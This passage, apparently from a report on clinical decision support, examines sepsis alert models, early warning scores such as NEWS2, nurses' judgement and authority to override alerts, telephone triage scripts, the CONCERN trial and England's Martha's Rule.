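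*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) reports that Epic's sepsis model appeared more accurate when researchers included data from after clinicians already suspected sepsis. The model correctly picked out high-risk patients 87% of the time when researchers counted its scores from the whole hospital stay. The figure fell to 63% when they used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53%, close to the 50% expected by chance, when they used only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

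### Why most alerts are false

Even a good model produces mostly false alarms if few patients have the disease. Suppose a model catches 60% of patients with sepsis and wrongly flags 6% of the others. The table shows the results for 1,000 patients as sepsis becomes more common.

| Share of patients with sepsis | Cases caught | Cases missed | False alarms | Share of flagged patients who have sepsis |
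|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6 | 4 | 59 | 9% |
| 3.5% | 21 | 14 | 58 | 27% |
| 20% | 120 | 80 | 48 | 71% |

The model is equally good in all three rows. If *p* is the share of patients with sepsis,

share of flagged patients who have sepsis = (*p* × sensitivity) ÷ [*p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)].

When *p* is small, the second part of the denominator is much larger than the first, because even a small percentage of a very large group of well patients is many people. Lowering the threshold to catch more cases makes the imbalance worse.

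In the middle row, the alert raises the chance of sepsis from 3.5% to 27%, so it is useful even though 73% of alerts are false. That is an excellent reason for a nurse to go and look at the patient, but a poor reason to start two litres of fluid without looking. How strictly a nurse should have to follow an alert therefore depends on what it tells her to do.

### Epic's sepsis models

Hundreds of US hospitals were using Epic's first sepsis model before outside researchers published a large test of it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) covers 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019.

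| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, and 88% of those it flagged did not have it. Doctors were already treating most of the septic patients it flagged. Only 183 of them had not received antibiotics promptly, so staff would have had to respond to about 38 flagged patients to find one whose treatment the alert might have sped up.

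These results fit Beebe's experience. The union's magazine quotes her as saying that "that thing never went off" for patients she had sent to intensive care (National Nurses United, 2024). A later study of nine hospitals found that the model did worse where more patients had cancer (University of Michigan, *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*). Epic replies that studies in clinical settings found its model improved outcomes. Singh accepts that Epic's own analysis was not wrong, given its definition of sepsis, but thinks the definition has little clinical meaning.

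In 2022, Epic released a second model, which each hospital can adjust using its own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. They used the area under the curve to measure how well each model ranked patients. This is the chance that a random patient with sepsis scores higher than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

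| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve at the four systems | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis, with the threshold set to catch 60% of cases | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The second model did better everywhere. In the cases it detected, the score typically crossed the threshold between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before a clinician first ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, which could be enough time to make a difference. But most alerts were still false. The software recalculates the score every 15 minutes, so one patient's score can cross the threshold many times. A hospital would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began in the next 12 hours.

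The same score also meant different things in different places. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan would have needed a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia a threshold of 37. A hospital that borrowed another's threshold could miss many cases or overwhelm its nurses with alerts. Wong and colleagues did not study whether the model saved lives. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 organisations still used the first model.

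### TREWS and prompt responses

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which Johns Hopkins University developed with the company Bayesian Health, has a better reputation among clinicians. On clinicians' advice, the version its developers studied at five hospitals sent an alert only after a sign that an organ was failing. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that TREWS caught 82% of sepsis cases and that clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of its 31,591 alerts. At one large health system with Epic's model, staff acknowledged only 13% of alerts.

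Clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the TREWS alerts they evaluated. The figure for Epic's first model was 12%, which suggests that TREWS alerts were more often worth checking, though the two figures are not directly comparable because a clinician who has just read an alert may be inclined to agree with it. Another likely reason for the high response, raised by a medical adviser to the American Medical Association in Smith's *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts*, is that TREWS showed which facts had triggered each alert. Beebe complained to the Journal that she lacked this information when an algorithm flagged her patient: "I can't know why."

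The main analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower, or about 19% in relative terms, among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the others. They also got their first antibiotic order nearly two hours sooner.

This does not prove that prompt confirmation saved lives. As *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* (2026) points out, nobody randomised how clinicians responded. A ward with enough staff may confirm alerts quickly and also give better care in other ways. Patients with obvious sepsis may be confirmed quickly and also be easier to treat. That kind of difference explained the apparent benefit of complying with SEP-1, Medicare's sepsis measure, which disappeared once researchers adjusted for difficult diagnoses. If clinicians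 respond fastest to the sickest patients, the comparison could instead understate the benefit of prompt confirmation. Every patient in the comparison had an alert, so it cannot show how they would have fared in a hospital without TREWS.

### Randomised trials of sepsis alerts

The largest randomised trial, SCREEN, tested a much simpler tool. The trial, which Yaseen Arabi and colleagues published in 2025, covered 60,055 ward patients in five Saudi hospitals. The software raised an alert if a patient had two of three signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure or an altered mental state. All the wards started with the alerts hidden, then switched to visible alerts group by group in random order. The results are in Critical Care Reviews.

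| | Visible alerts | Hidden alerts | Difference after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital within 90 days | 3.2% | 3.1% | 15% lower risk |
| Emergency resuscitation call | 1.0% | 0.6% | 24% higher odds |
| Started dialysis or similar treatment | 4.5% | 3.6% | 20% higher odds |
| *C. difficile*, a gut infection linked to antibiotics | 0.6% | 0.5% | 30% higher odds |

The raw death rates were almost the same with and without visible alerts. The benefit appears only after adjusting for when each patient was admitted and to which ward. Adjusting makes sense because wards switched to visible alerts as the Covid pandemic progressed, and 11.8% of the patients with visible alerts had Covid on admission, against 5.2% of the rest. If the adjustment is right, the alerts prevented about one death for every 200 patients screened. But the result is less convincing than if the benefit were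 visible in the raw figures, because it depends so heavily on a statistical model.

The alerts changed what staff did. Among patients who triggered one, 14.4% got fluid through a drip within 12 hours when the alert was visible, compared with 6.8% when it was hidden. The trial cannot show whether the extra fluid and antibiotics caused the extra dialysis and gut infections, but critics of automatic sepsis treatment would expect these harms.

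Trials of more sophisticated alerts have been smaller and have mostly measured the speed of treatment. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, includes a Thai trial in which a machine-learning alert raised the share of sepsis patients who got antibiotics within an hour from 60% to 68%, though the typical wait fell by only four minutes. In a trial of 598 emergency patients, a sepsis flag that also notified a pharmacist cut the typical wait from 3.0 hours to 2.3, and patients spent slightly more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital. Notifying the pharmacist may explain much of the improvement, because someone with the authority and time to prepare the drug heard about the patient at once.

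*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (2024) pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death with alerts. However, hospitals often introduce alerts together with training and new treatment routines, and comparing deaths before and after the change cannot separate their effects.

### Doctors' early judgement against the scores

Emergency doctors can be very good at recognising sepsis without an alert. Knack and colleagues asked doctors at a US teaching hospital to rate the chance of sepsis from 0 to 100 within 15 minutes of a critically ill patient's arrival. Of the 2,484 patients, about one in ten left hospital with a diagnosis of sepsis. The doctors' typical rating was 81 for those patients and 8 for the others. Morgenstern (2024), in *Gestalt is better than decision tools for identifying sepsis*, gives the results:

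| | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Doctors' judgement | 0.90 |
| Statistical model fitted to the hospital's own patients | 0.84 |
| Four standard scores | 0.66 to 0.67 |

Since this measures ranking, a lower threshold alone does not explain the doctors' better results. But the scores were at a disadvantage because, at 15 minutes, only 7% of patients had enough data for one of them and 2% for another. The final diagnosis also came from hospital codes, which partly reflect what the doctors believed, so a doctor who suspected sepsis early could have made that diagnosis more likely to be recorded.

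Morgenstern, who admits he dislikes sepsis targets and decision tools, thinks the doctors were even better than these figures indicate. Ten patients the doctors had rated unlikely to have sepsis later got the diagnosis, but some probably developed it after leaving the emergency department, and all ten received antibiotics there anyway. He also acknowledges, in the tools' favour, that being asked about sepsis may have reminded some doctors to consider it.

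The doctors were mostly senior and were standing beside people who were obviously very ill. A ward alert is instead meant for the patient who worsens at 4 a.m. when nobody is thinking about sepsis. One of the standard scores that did badly here uses the same three signs as the SCREEN alert. If SCREEN's adjusted result is right, a tool can be much worse than a doctor at recognising sepsis and still save lives by getting someone to the bedside.

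### Letting nurses filter the alerts

A nurse usually has to separate the real cases from the false alarms. Among the 1,000 patients, 3.5% of whom have sepsis, the model flags 79, and 21 of those have it. If nurses examine all 79 and pass on 90% of the real cases and 30% of the false alarms, doctors hear about roughly 36 patients, of whom 19 have sepsis. The proportion of reported patients who have sepsis rises from about one in four to one in two, but the nurses wrongly dismiss two real cases. If the protocol forbids nurses to dismiss anything, doctors get all 79 calls and may start ignoring them.

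Wong and colleagues recommend bedside checks by nurses for this reason. Fortune's *1 in 3 Americans who die in hospital had sepsis* (2024) describes software that alerts emergency nurses, who can relay the information to doctors. The software sends no alert if another condition explains the pattern better. *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine* reports that deaths from sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points after a hospital introduced an alert for nurses in its emergency department, though this was another before-and-after comparison.

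Kaiser Permanente, a large US health provider, uses an alert in its northern California hospitals for patients who are getting worse for any reason. It says that specially trained nurses in a remote team first check each alert against the patient's record, and contact the hospital's rapid response team only if they think someone should see the patient. In a comparison, 15.8% of patients with the system and 20.4% of those without it died within 30 days of an alert.

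False alerts still take up nurses' time after filtering. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse on a Kaiser response team in Modesto, estimates that about half the alerts that reach him are false. He told the union's magazine that he could spend nearly an hour on them, because he had to call the doctor and both had to write a report, and that this kept him from checking on patients he knew were very ill. Kaiser says it tests its tools rigorously and that care teams still make the decisions.

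A nurse's response to an alert also affects the doctor. *It Takes Two to Make It Right*, a study in operations management, examines how nurses' responses to sepsis alerts influence whether doctors complete the required steps. Because so many alerts are false, a doctor on another ward has more reason to come if told that the patient is newly confused and has cold hands than if told only that an alert has fired. If nurses merely pass alerts on because the protocol requires it, doctors miss these details and cannot tell whether the nurse is worried or just complying.

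### Scripts for nurses on the telephone

A nurse giving advice by telephone cannot see or touch the patient, so the case for making her follow a script is stronger. The script reminds her to ask about chest pain when the caller mentions only an upset stomach, and callers with the same symptoms should get the same advice whoever answers. But she may hear breathlessness or fear that no question covers.

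The Markup interviewed seven current and former Kaiser advice nurses for *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care* (2026). They said managers tell them to keep to a script, give no more than two or three pieces of advice, and finish within 15 minutes. Calls with an interpreter often take 30 minutes or more. One nurse feared a reprimand, so she cut short her words of comfort to an elderly woman who had just learned she was dying of cancer. In 2024, Kaiser also tested an AI tool that rated nurses' empathy and tone of voice. The test ended that November after nurses petitioned against it.

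Kaiser denies using average call time to assess performance or enforcing limits on it. It says that people review the output of any tools in its call centres, and that these tools support its quality checks. The nurses' accounts are detailed and consistent, but several came from union representatives shortly before the union was due to negotiate a new contract. Nobody has shown that patients were harmed. A request for state records turned up no patient complaints about call times, though callers might not know what a nurse had left out, and nurses rarely learn what happens to a patient after the call.

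The nurses say they can depart from the software's recommendation, but Pa Vue, a nurse and union representative, says she has seen colleagues get lower performance scores for doing so, or for booking an appointment without consulting a doctor. Vue's own score was reduced because she repeated advice to a caller whose symptoms made her worry about a heart problem. A penalty weeks later can deter a nurse as effectively as a warning on the screen. It also falls hardest on unusual calls, which take the longest and are the ones a script is most likely to get wrong.

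England relies more heavily on scripts. People who ring the NHS 111 helpline usually speak first to a call handler who is not a nurse or doctor. The handler reads out questions from NHS Pathways, a decision support system that screens for emergencies first and then recommends, for example, an ambulance, an emergency department, a GP or care at home. A handler who thinks the recommendation is too urgent cannot choose a less urgent one and has to pass the call to a clinician.

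Clinicians who re-check these calls often disagree with the script. Anderson and Roland (2015) studied a scheme in Cambridgeshire in which GPs reviewed nearly 1,500 calls where the handler's script had pointed to an emergency department. The GPs agreed with the script in only about a quarter. Sexton, Atherton and colleagues (2023), in *Clinician-led secondary triage in England's urgent care delivery*, found that clinicians lowered the urgency of most calls they re-checked but raised it for some.

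The script is cautious partly by design, because a handler without clinical training cannot safely judge which chest pains to discount. Nor does the clinicians' disagreement with the script show that they were right, since that would require following the patients they sent elsewhere. But the upgraded calls are hard to dismiss as excess caution, and they suggest that the script misses some urgent cases as well as overstating the urgency of many minor ones. It makes sense to bind an untrained handler to a script and let a clinician change the result, but it is harder to justify binding an experienced nurse in the same way.

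### Why the same alert binds a nurse more than a doctor

Hart and the doctor both judged that the patient should not get the fluids. Only the doctor could change the treatment by writing a new order, so Hart's refusal looked like defiance.

Part of the difference is legal, since a nurse who rejects an order generally needs a doctor to replace it. This matters more for some alerts than others. If Beebe had declined to draw blood, her patient would only have missed a test, but if Hart had refused the fluids and no doctor had come, a woman's dangerously low blood pressure would have gone untreated. A right to refuse would have been of limited use to Hart without a doctor nearby, and one came only because somebody overheard the argument.

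The nurse also risks more by disagreeing. Suppose that wrongly following an alert and wrongly overriding it would harm the patient equally. A doctor who thinks only of the patient should override when the alert is more likely wrong than right. Now suppose a nurse expects a reprimand if she overrides wrongly but no blame if she follows a wrong alert, and she weighs the reprimand twice as heavily as the harm to the patient. She will override only if she is more than 75% sure the alert is wrong. If she is between 50% and 75% sure, she will follow an alert she believes is probably wrong, and the record will show that she agreed with it.

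Removing the threat of punishment would lower her threshold again. This is why National Nurses United wants nurses to be able to override AI without risking discipline, and why California legislators have considered protecting them. Hospitals could also make clear who is responsible for a mistake. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) reports that employers often expect nurses to use untested AI tools without guidance on who is responsible for the tools' errors.

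There are reasons not to give nurses and doctors identical powers. Nurses' training and experience vary widely, a patient needs one person in charge of the treatment, and a nurse who holds back fluids from someone in true septic shock can do great harm within an hour. But none of these reasons requires a nurse to give a treatment she believes is dangerous while she waits for a doctor to answer the phone. A protocol could let her pause the fluids and say why, and require a doctor to see the patient within minutes. For the pause to be safe at night, the hospital would have to make sure a doctor was free to come.

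## Nurses' worry compared with early warning scores

Sepsis alerts cover one condition, but hospitals also use early warning scores to detect patients who are getting worse for any reason. English hospitals mostly use NEWS2, which the Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017) sets out. The College wanted every hospital to use the same score, because staff who moved between hospitals had to learn a different one each time.

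### Scoring one patient

A nurse using NEWS2 gives 0 to 3 points to each of six vital signs, depending on how far it is from normal, and adds 2 points if the patient needs extra oxygen. The maximum is 20. Suppose a man of 67 is on a surgical ward two days after a bowel operation. At 6 p.m. his nurse takes these readings:

| Sign | Reading | What scores 0 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 22 | 12 to 20 | 2 |
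| Oxygen in the blood | 95% | 96% or more | 1 |
| Extra oxygen | No | No | 0 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 108 | 111 to 219 | 1 |
| Pulse | 96 | 51 to 90 | 1 |
| Consciousness | Alert | Alert, with no new confusion | 0 |
| Temperature | 38.2°C | 36.1 to 38.0°C | 1 |
| Total | | | 6 |

Together, these readings warrant an urgent review, though none would alarm anyone by itself. The Royal College of Physicians' *Chart 4* (2017) lists the response each total score triggers.

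| Score | How often to check the patient | Who responds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least every 12 hours | Nobody; routine checks continue |
| 1 to 4 | At least every 4 to 6 hours | A registered nurse, who decides whether to check more often or call for help |
| 3 points for a single sign | At least hourly | The patient's own doctors, who review the case |
| 5 or 6 | At least hourly | A clinician or team skilled in acute illness, urgently |
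| 7 or more | Continuously | A critical care team, as an emergency |

Patients with higher early warning scores are more likely to die. Among 2,003 emergency patients with sepsis, 5.5% of those whose first score was 4 or less died within 30 days, compared with 27.6% of those whose first score was 9 or more. But 5.5% is still a high death rate for a group classed as low risk.

The College makes it easier to escalate care when the score is low than to hold back when it is high. If a nurse is worried about a patient, the patient should get an urgent review whatever the score. If she thinks the score is too high, she should consult someone more senior, and staff should record their reasons for not acting on it. This makes sense because an unnecessary review usually does much less harm than a missed decline.

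### A worried nurse and a score of 0

At 2 p.m. the same man had scored 0. He was taking 20 breaths a minute, his oxygen was 96%, his systolic blood pressure was 111, his pulse was 90 and his temperature was 38.0°C. All five readings were at the edge of the normal range, and the smallest recordable worsening in each would have raised his score to 6. His systolic pressure is usually about 150, so 111 was a steep fall, but the score does not take that into account.

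His nurse was already worried at 2 p.m. He had left his lunch, his hands were cold, he was answering in two or three words, and he said he felt worse than the day before. Going by the score alone, she did not have to check him again until 2 a.m.

Nurses report noticing many things like these. In *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, Douw and colleagues (2015) reviewed the research and found 37 signs, which they grouped under ten headings. *Piloting a Nurse-Led Critical Care Outreach Service* lists the ten headings, and the table compares them with what NEWS2 records.

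| What makes nurses worry | Whether it affects NEWS2 |
|---|---|
| Change in breathing | Only the rate and the oxygen level |
| Change in circulation | Only blood pressure and pulse |
| Violent shivering | Only if the temperature is abnormal |
| Change in mental state | Yes, if the patient is newly confused or less alert |
| Agitation | Yes, if it is new |
| Pain | No |
| Not recovering as expected | No |
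| Patient says they feel unwell | No |
| Something the nurse observes but finds hard to measure | No |
| Conviction that something is wrong, without a reason | No |

Nurses often said they had been worried before the vital signs changed. However, the studies in the review were retrospective, which probably makes the nurses' worry look more predictive than it was. A nurse whose patient has collapsed is likely to remember feeling uneasy, and researchers who start from collapses don't ask about the patients who worried her but went home well.

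### Knowing more than one can tell

The last heading in Douw's list, a conviction without a reason, is the hardest to defend to a doctor on the phone. The philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the classic defence of such knowledge in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), where he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". His example was that people can pick out a familiar face from thousands of others but cannot say which features they recognised it by. Polanyi argued that they notice the features only as parts of the whole face. In the same way, a nurse may notice a man's cold hands and short answers only as parts of his overall decline, and so may be unable to name one decisive sign if a doctor asks for it.

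Other people may still be able to capture what a nurse knows but cannot explain. Polanyi pointed out that police can help a witness rebuild a face by offering a choice of noses and mouths. A worry checklist helps nurses in much the same way. Some of the skill is still tacit, because the witness cannot explain how they know which nose is right.

In *From Novice to Expert* (1984), the American nursing researcher Patricia Benner described how nurses develop this skill. She adapted a five-stage model that Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus had based partly on chess players and pilots. A novice follows rules that apply to every patient, such as calling a doctor if blood pressure falls below a set figure. A competent nurse, with two or three years in similar work, can plan and decide what matters most. An expert grasps the situation as a whole without working through rules. Benner thought experts could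 perform worse if they were made to go back to explicit rules.

If Benner is right, a protocol can help a new nurse and hinder an experienced one on the same ward. But her evidence came mainly from interviews and observation, including nurses' accounts of cases where their skill had made a difference. We can learn from such accounts what expertise is like, but not how often a nurse who feels sure is right.

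### When intuition deserves trust

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein took up this question from opposite sides in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Kahneman had spent his career studying errors of judgement and admired Meehl's work on formulas, while Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds without comparing options. They agreed that intuition can be trusted when two conditions are met. The signs a person can pick up must be reliably linked to what happens next, and the person must have had the chance to learn those links through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. They also agreed that a person's confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right.

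Kahneman and Klein give one example of nurses in intensive care for newborn babies who could sometimes detect a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back. At first the nurses could not say how. When researchers took them through particular cases in detail, they identified the signs they had used, some of which were not yet in the medical literature.

Ward nurses meet the first condition fairly well. Failing circulation tends to cause cold skin, fast breathing and confusion, though less reliably in the very old. Nurses get plenty of practice at looking at patients, but much less at seeing them deteriorate. In *The fifth vital sign?*, Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019) recorded 169 of the events they were trying to predict in 31,159 patient-shifts on four wards at the Mayo Clinic in the US, or about one in 184. At that rate, a nurse with five patients would see one about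 every 37 shifts, or roughly once in two months.

Ward nursing falls furthest short on feedback. A patient who gets worse overnight, after the nurse has gone home, may be in another unit by the time she returns. If she was not worried about him, nobody has a reason to tell her what happened. If she was worried and a doctor gave him fluids, his recovery could mean that she was right and the treatment worked, or that he was never in danger. Over years of such work, a nurse's confidence can grow faster than her accuracy.

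A hospital could improve the feedback cheaply by telling nurses what happened to the patients they handed over. Visits from critical care nurses may help too. In the outreach pilot, most of the ward nurses who answered a questionnaire said they had learned from the visits and felt more confident afterwards, though the pilot did not show whether their judgement had improved.

Kahneman and Klein also warned that professionals can be expert at one part of their work and poor at another. A nurse may be good at recognising that a patient is getting worse but poor at working out why. In that case, the nurse's worry, like a sepsis alert, is a better reason to examine the patient than to start a particular treatment.

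### Worry and scores on the same patients

Douw's group later turned nine of the ten headings into a checklist, the Dutch-Early-Nurse-Worry-Indicator-Score, and tested it prospectively on 3,522 surgical patients at a Dutch university hospital. Of these, 102 died unexpectedly or needed unplanned intensive or high-dependency care. The area under the curve, which measures how well a method ranks patients by risk, was 0.86 for the vital signs score, 0.85 for the worry checklist and 0.91 for the two together. The checklist was therefore no better than the vital signs score, but it added information that the score lacked.

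At the Mayo Clinic, nurses rated their worry about each patient on a five-point scale at the start of a shift and whenever their worry increased. The ratings predicted transfer to intensive care within 24 hours very well, with an area under the curve of 0.92. Nurses with more than a year's experience were right 79% of the time, compared with 68% for newer nurses, which is consistent with Benner's view that nurses' judgement improves with experience.

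These results probably make worry look like a better predictor than it is. A worried nurse calls a doctor, and the doctor may move the patient to intensive care partly because the nurse is worried. Her worry then helps cause the event it is supposed to predict.

The main review of the subject has the same problem. Veldhuis, Ridderikhof and colleagues (2022), in *Performance of early warning and risk stratification scores versus clinical judgement*, found only six studies, with 6,419 emergency patients, and judged four of the studies to be at high risk of bias.

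| Outcome | Studies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 2 | No significant difference |
| Deterioration | 1 | No significant difference |
| Admission to intensive care | 2 | Clinicians better |
| Severe adverse events | 1 | Clinicians better |

Clinicians decide who goes to intensive care, which probably explains why they predict it better than a score does. They had no such advantage in predicting death, and they predicted it no better than the scores did. All six studies were set in emergency departments, so they provide little evidence about wards.

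Judgement alone can miss many sick people. *Use of prehospital early warning scores to predict short‐term mortality*, a review of scores used by ambulance crews, includes a 2012 study by Fullerton and colleagues. In that study, the crews' judgement had a specificity of 94% but a sensitivity of only 62%. Adding a score identified more of the critically ill but also produced more false alarms.

Nurses also cannot worry about abnormal vital signs they don't know about. Langkjaer, Bundgaard and colleagues (2022), in *How nurses use National Early Warning Score and Individual Early Warning Score*, cite a study of Danish general wards before they adopted NEWS. One in five patients developed abnormal vital signs, and these patients were three times as likely to die within 30 days. In half of the cases, the nurses did not know about the abnormal signs. Much of the value of an early warning score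 may come from making staff take the readings.

NEWS can also miss patients at high risk. It leaves out age, and *One Score Fits All?*, a 2026 review, reports a Danish study in which NEWS underestimated the risk of death in people over 80. *Predicting patient deterioration by nurse intuition* notes that a patient having a heart attack can score below 5 and still need emergency treatment.

### Letting nurses change the score

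If worry adds information, nurses could add it to the score. In *Clinical assessment as a part of an early warning score*, Nielsen, Langkjær and colleagues (2022) tested this in a Danish trial of 90,964 patients. They randomly assigned groups of patients to ordinary NEWS or to a version in which nurses could subtract up to 4 points from the usual total or add up to 6, depending on how the patient seemed to them.

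Langkjaer and colleagues, several of whom worked on the trial, report that the adjustable score did as well as NEWS on deaths within 30 days overall and slightly reduced the number of routine measurements. But more surgical patients died with the adjustable score. This difference could be due to chance, which is more likely when a trial looks at several groups of patients. It is also the harm one would expect if nurses lowered the scores of patients who looked well after an operation and then checked them less often. The Royal College of Physicians' rule avoids this risk by letting worry increase the response without letting one nurse's reassurance reduce it.

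Langkjaer and colleagues also spent 180 hours watching 32 Danish nurses use the two scores. When the nurses were busy, they sometimes sent a nursing student or healthcare assistant to take the readings, and on some wards this was normal practice. The hospital gets a score without the experienced look at the patient that should go with it. Even among the nurses, 21 of the 32 had been in the job for less than five years. On a neurology ward where many patients had high scores, a nurse said that the staff were used to emergencies and not nervous about patients deteriorating. Their calm may have been justified, but staff can also get used to signs that ought to worry them.

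In *Nurses' Experiences and Perceptions of two Early Warning Score systems*, Danish nurses said that the scores helped them spot patients who were getting worse, but that the lack of flexibility frustrated them. They also said they were afraid of making a mistake when they changed a score.

### The CONCERN trial

Nurses often record their worries in comments added to their readings, but *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors* notes that other staff rarely look at these comments. With a paper chart, a nurse could circle a value in red or clip a coloured sheet to the front, but electronic records offer no good equivalent.

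CONCERN (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs) is a machine-learning model that tries to recover this lost signal by inferring nurses' worry from their charting. University of Colorado Anschutz explains that nurses who are concerned about a patient "change how they measure the patient". Suppose the nurse on the surgical ward takes the man's vital signs three times between 2 and 4 p.m., although his score requires only one check in 12 hours, and adds a comment each time. If his readings don't change, his NEWS2 score stays at 0. CONCERN treats the extra checks and comments as a warning. It updates its estimate every hour and shows it to the whole team as green, yellow or red.

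Sarah Rossetti of Columbia University and her colleagues published a trial of the system in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. They randomly assigned 74 hospital units in two US health systems to see the CONCERN scores or continue with usual care. The trial ran for a year and covered 60,893 hospital stays. The results reported here come from Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* and from summaries by NEJM Journal Watch and Liu.

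| Outcome | Result with CONCERN |
|---|---|
| Deaths in hospital | 0.55%, against 0.95% with usual care |
| Risk of death after adjustment | 36% lower (plausible range 22% to 47%) |
| Length of stay | More than half a day shorter on average |
| Transfers to intensive care | About 25% more likely |

That is one fewer death for every 250 patients, a remarkable result for a coloured flag that leaves the team to decide what to do. According to Columbia, the model detected patients who were getting worse nearly two days earlier than traditional methods. If so, that would explain the extra transfers to intensive care, since doctors would have been moving patients while treatment could still save them.

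This explanation came after the results, though. The trial's protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, had listed unexpected transfers to intensive care among the bad outcomes the system was meant to reduce. Because deaths fell, the rise in transfers looks like a benefit, but a hospital that copies the system should plan for more intensive care beds. The trial also counted only deaths in hospital. Patients on the CONCERN units went home sooner, so some may have died after discharge instead, although this is unlikely to account for the whole difference.

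### A rule built out of judgement

CONCERN combines nurses' judgement with the consistency of a formula. It still depends on a nurse looking at each patient and deciding whether to go back to check again. Older formulas did not depend on experts in this way. Once Goldberg had fitted a formula to a psychologist's ratings, for example, he could use it on new patients without the psychologist.

It also lets her show others that she is worried without first having to find words for the man's appearance or persuade a doctor to take her seriously, both of which are difficult. The disadvantage is that the doctor can't tell from a red flag what she saw, and still has to ask her.

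Because the model reads behaviour, it can go wrong if the behaviour changes for reasons unrelated to worry:

- **Automatic charting.** If a wearable monitor records everyone's pulse every few minutes, frequent readings no longer mean that a nurse was concerned.
- **Other protocols.** A patient who scores 5 on NEWS2 must have hourly checks. A model that cannot tell these from checks a nurse chose to make will count the score a second time as if it were her opinion.
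- **Short staffing.** A nurse with ten patients may have no time for an extra check on any of them. Her patients could then look safest to the model on the shift when they are in most danger.
- **Awareness of the model.** Nurses may chart more than they need to so that a doctor will come, or stop phoning because they assume the flag has already told everyone.

The first of these may come from the same people who built the system. Rossetti also chairs 25x5, a campaign to cut the time that clinicians spend on documentation. AMIA, the American informatics association that runs it, says that CONCERN fits the campaign's aims. It does in one sense, because the model uses what nurses already write and requires no extra charting. But some of the charting that the campaign might remove as unnecessary could be what the model relies on. Cutting entries that every nurse must make for every patient should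 do little damage, since those entries don't reflect worry, but replacing optional entries would do more.

A year-long trial cannot show whether the signal will last. To find out, a hospital could check every few months how many patients rated red went on to deteriorate, and how many of those who deteriorated had been rated green. It could also retrain the model after any change in how nurses chart.

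### Concern as a trigger in its own right

A hospital can also let worry trigger a response directly, without a model. Byrne, Massey and colleagues (2025), in *When Nurses Worry*, note that warning systems often include nurses' worry as a reason to call for help when other signs are normal, though it is not always clear what counts as worry. England now has a national scheme of this kind, which patients and families can also use.

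Martha's Rule is named after Martha Mills, who was 13 when she fell off her bicycle and injured her pancreas. She developed sepsis in hospital and died in 2021, after what BBC News' *Martha's rule rolled out to all acute hospitals in England* describes as serious failings in her care. A coroner found that she would probably have survived if doctors had moved her to intensive care earlier. Her parents had raised concerns, and then campaigned for the right to a second opinion.

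Martha's Rule has three parts. Staff ask patients at least once a day whether they feel better or worse. Any member of staff can ask a different team for a review if they think that a patient is getting worse and that colleagues are not responding. Patients and families can do the same by phoning a helpline. The scheme began at 143 hospital sites in 2024, and NHS England's *Martha’s Rule rolled out to all acute hospitals* (2025) announced its extension to every acute hospital in England.

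The figures in NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) cover September 2024 to March 2026.

| Who called | Calls | Calls about a patient who was acutely getting worse |
|---|---|---|
| Family or carer | 9,682 | 2,814 (29%) |
| Patient | 1,862 | 369 (20%) |
| Staff | 1,937 | 1,153 (60%) |
| Total | 13,481 | 4,336 (32%) |

Calls from staff were twice as likely as calls from families to be about a real deterioration, but families identified more than twice as many such cases. Of the 4,336 calls, 574 led to a transfer, for example to intensive care, and 1,930 led to some other change in treatment. Even the patients' calls seem worthwhile, since one in five was about a real deterioration.

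From June 2025, hospitals also reported the early warning score before the call. It was available for 2,255 of the calls about deterioration, and in 1,816 (81%) it was too low to have triggered a review. More than two-thirds of those 1,816 calls led to a transfer or a change in treatment. NHS England concludes that the scheme finds patients whom the score would not have identified, but advises caution with these figures.

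The caution is justified. Patients with high scores should already be getting a review, so most calls will be about patients with low scores. The 81% therefore does not mean that the score misses four in five patients who are getting worse. Some of the 1,816 would have reached the threshold a few hours later anyway, and a "change in treatment" can be as minor as a blood test. There is also no comparison group to show how the patients would have done without the call. According to NHS England (2026), the NIHR, which funds health research, will pay for a fuller national evaluation.

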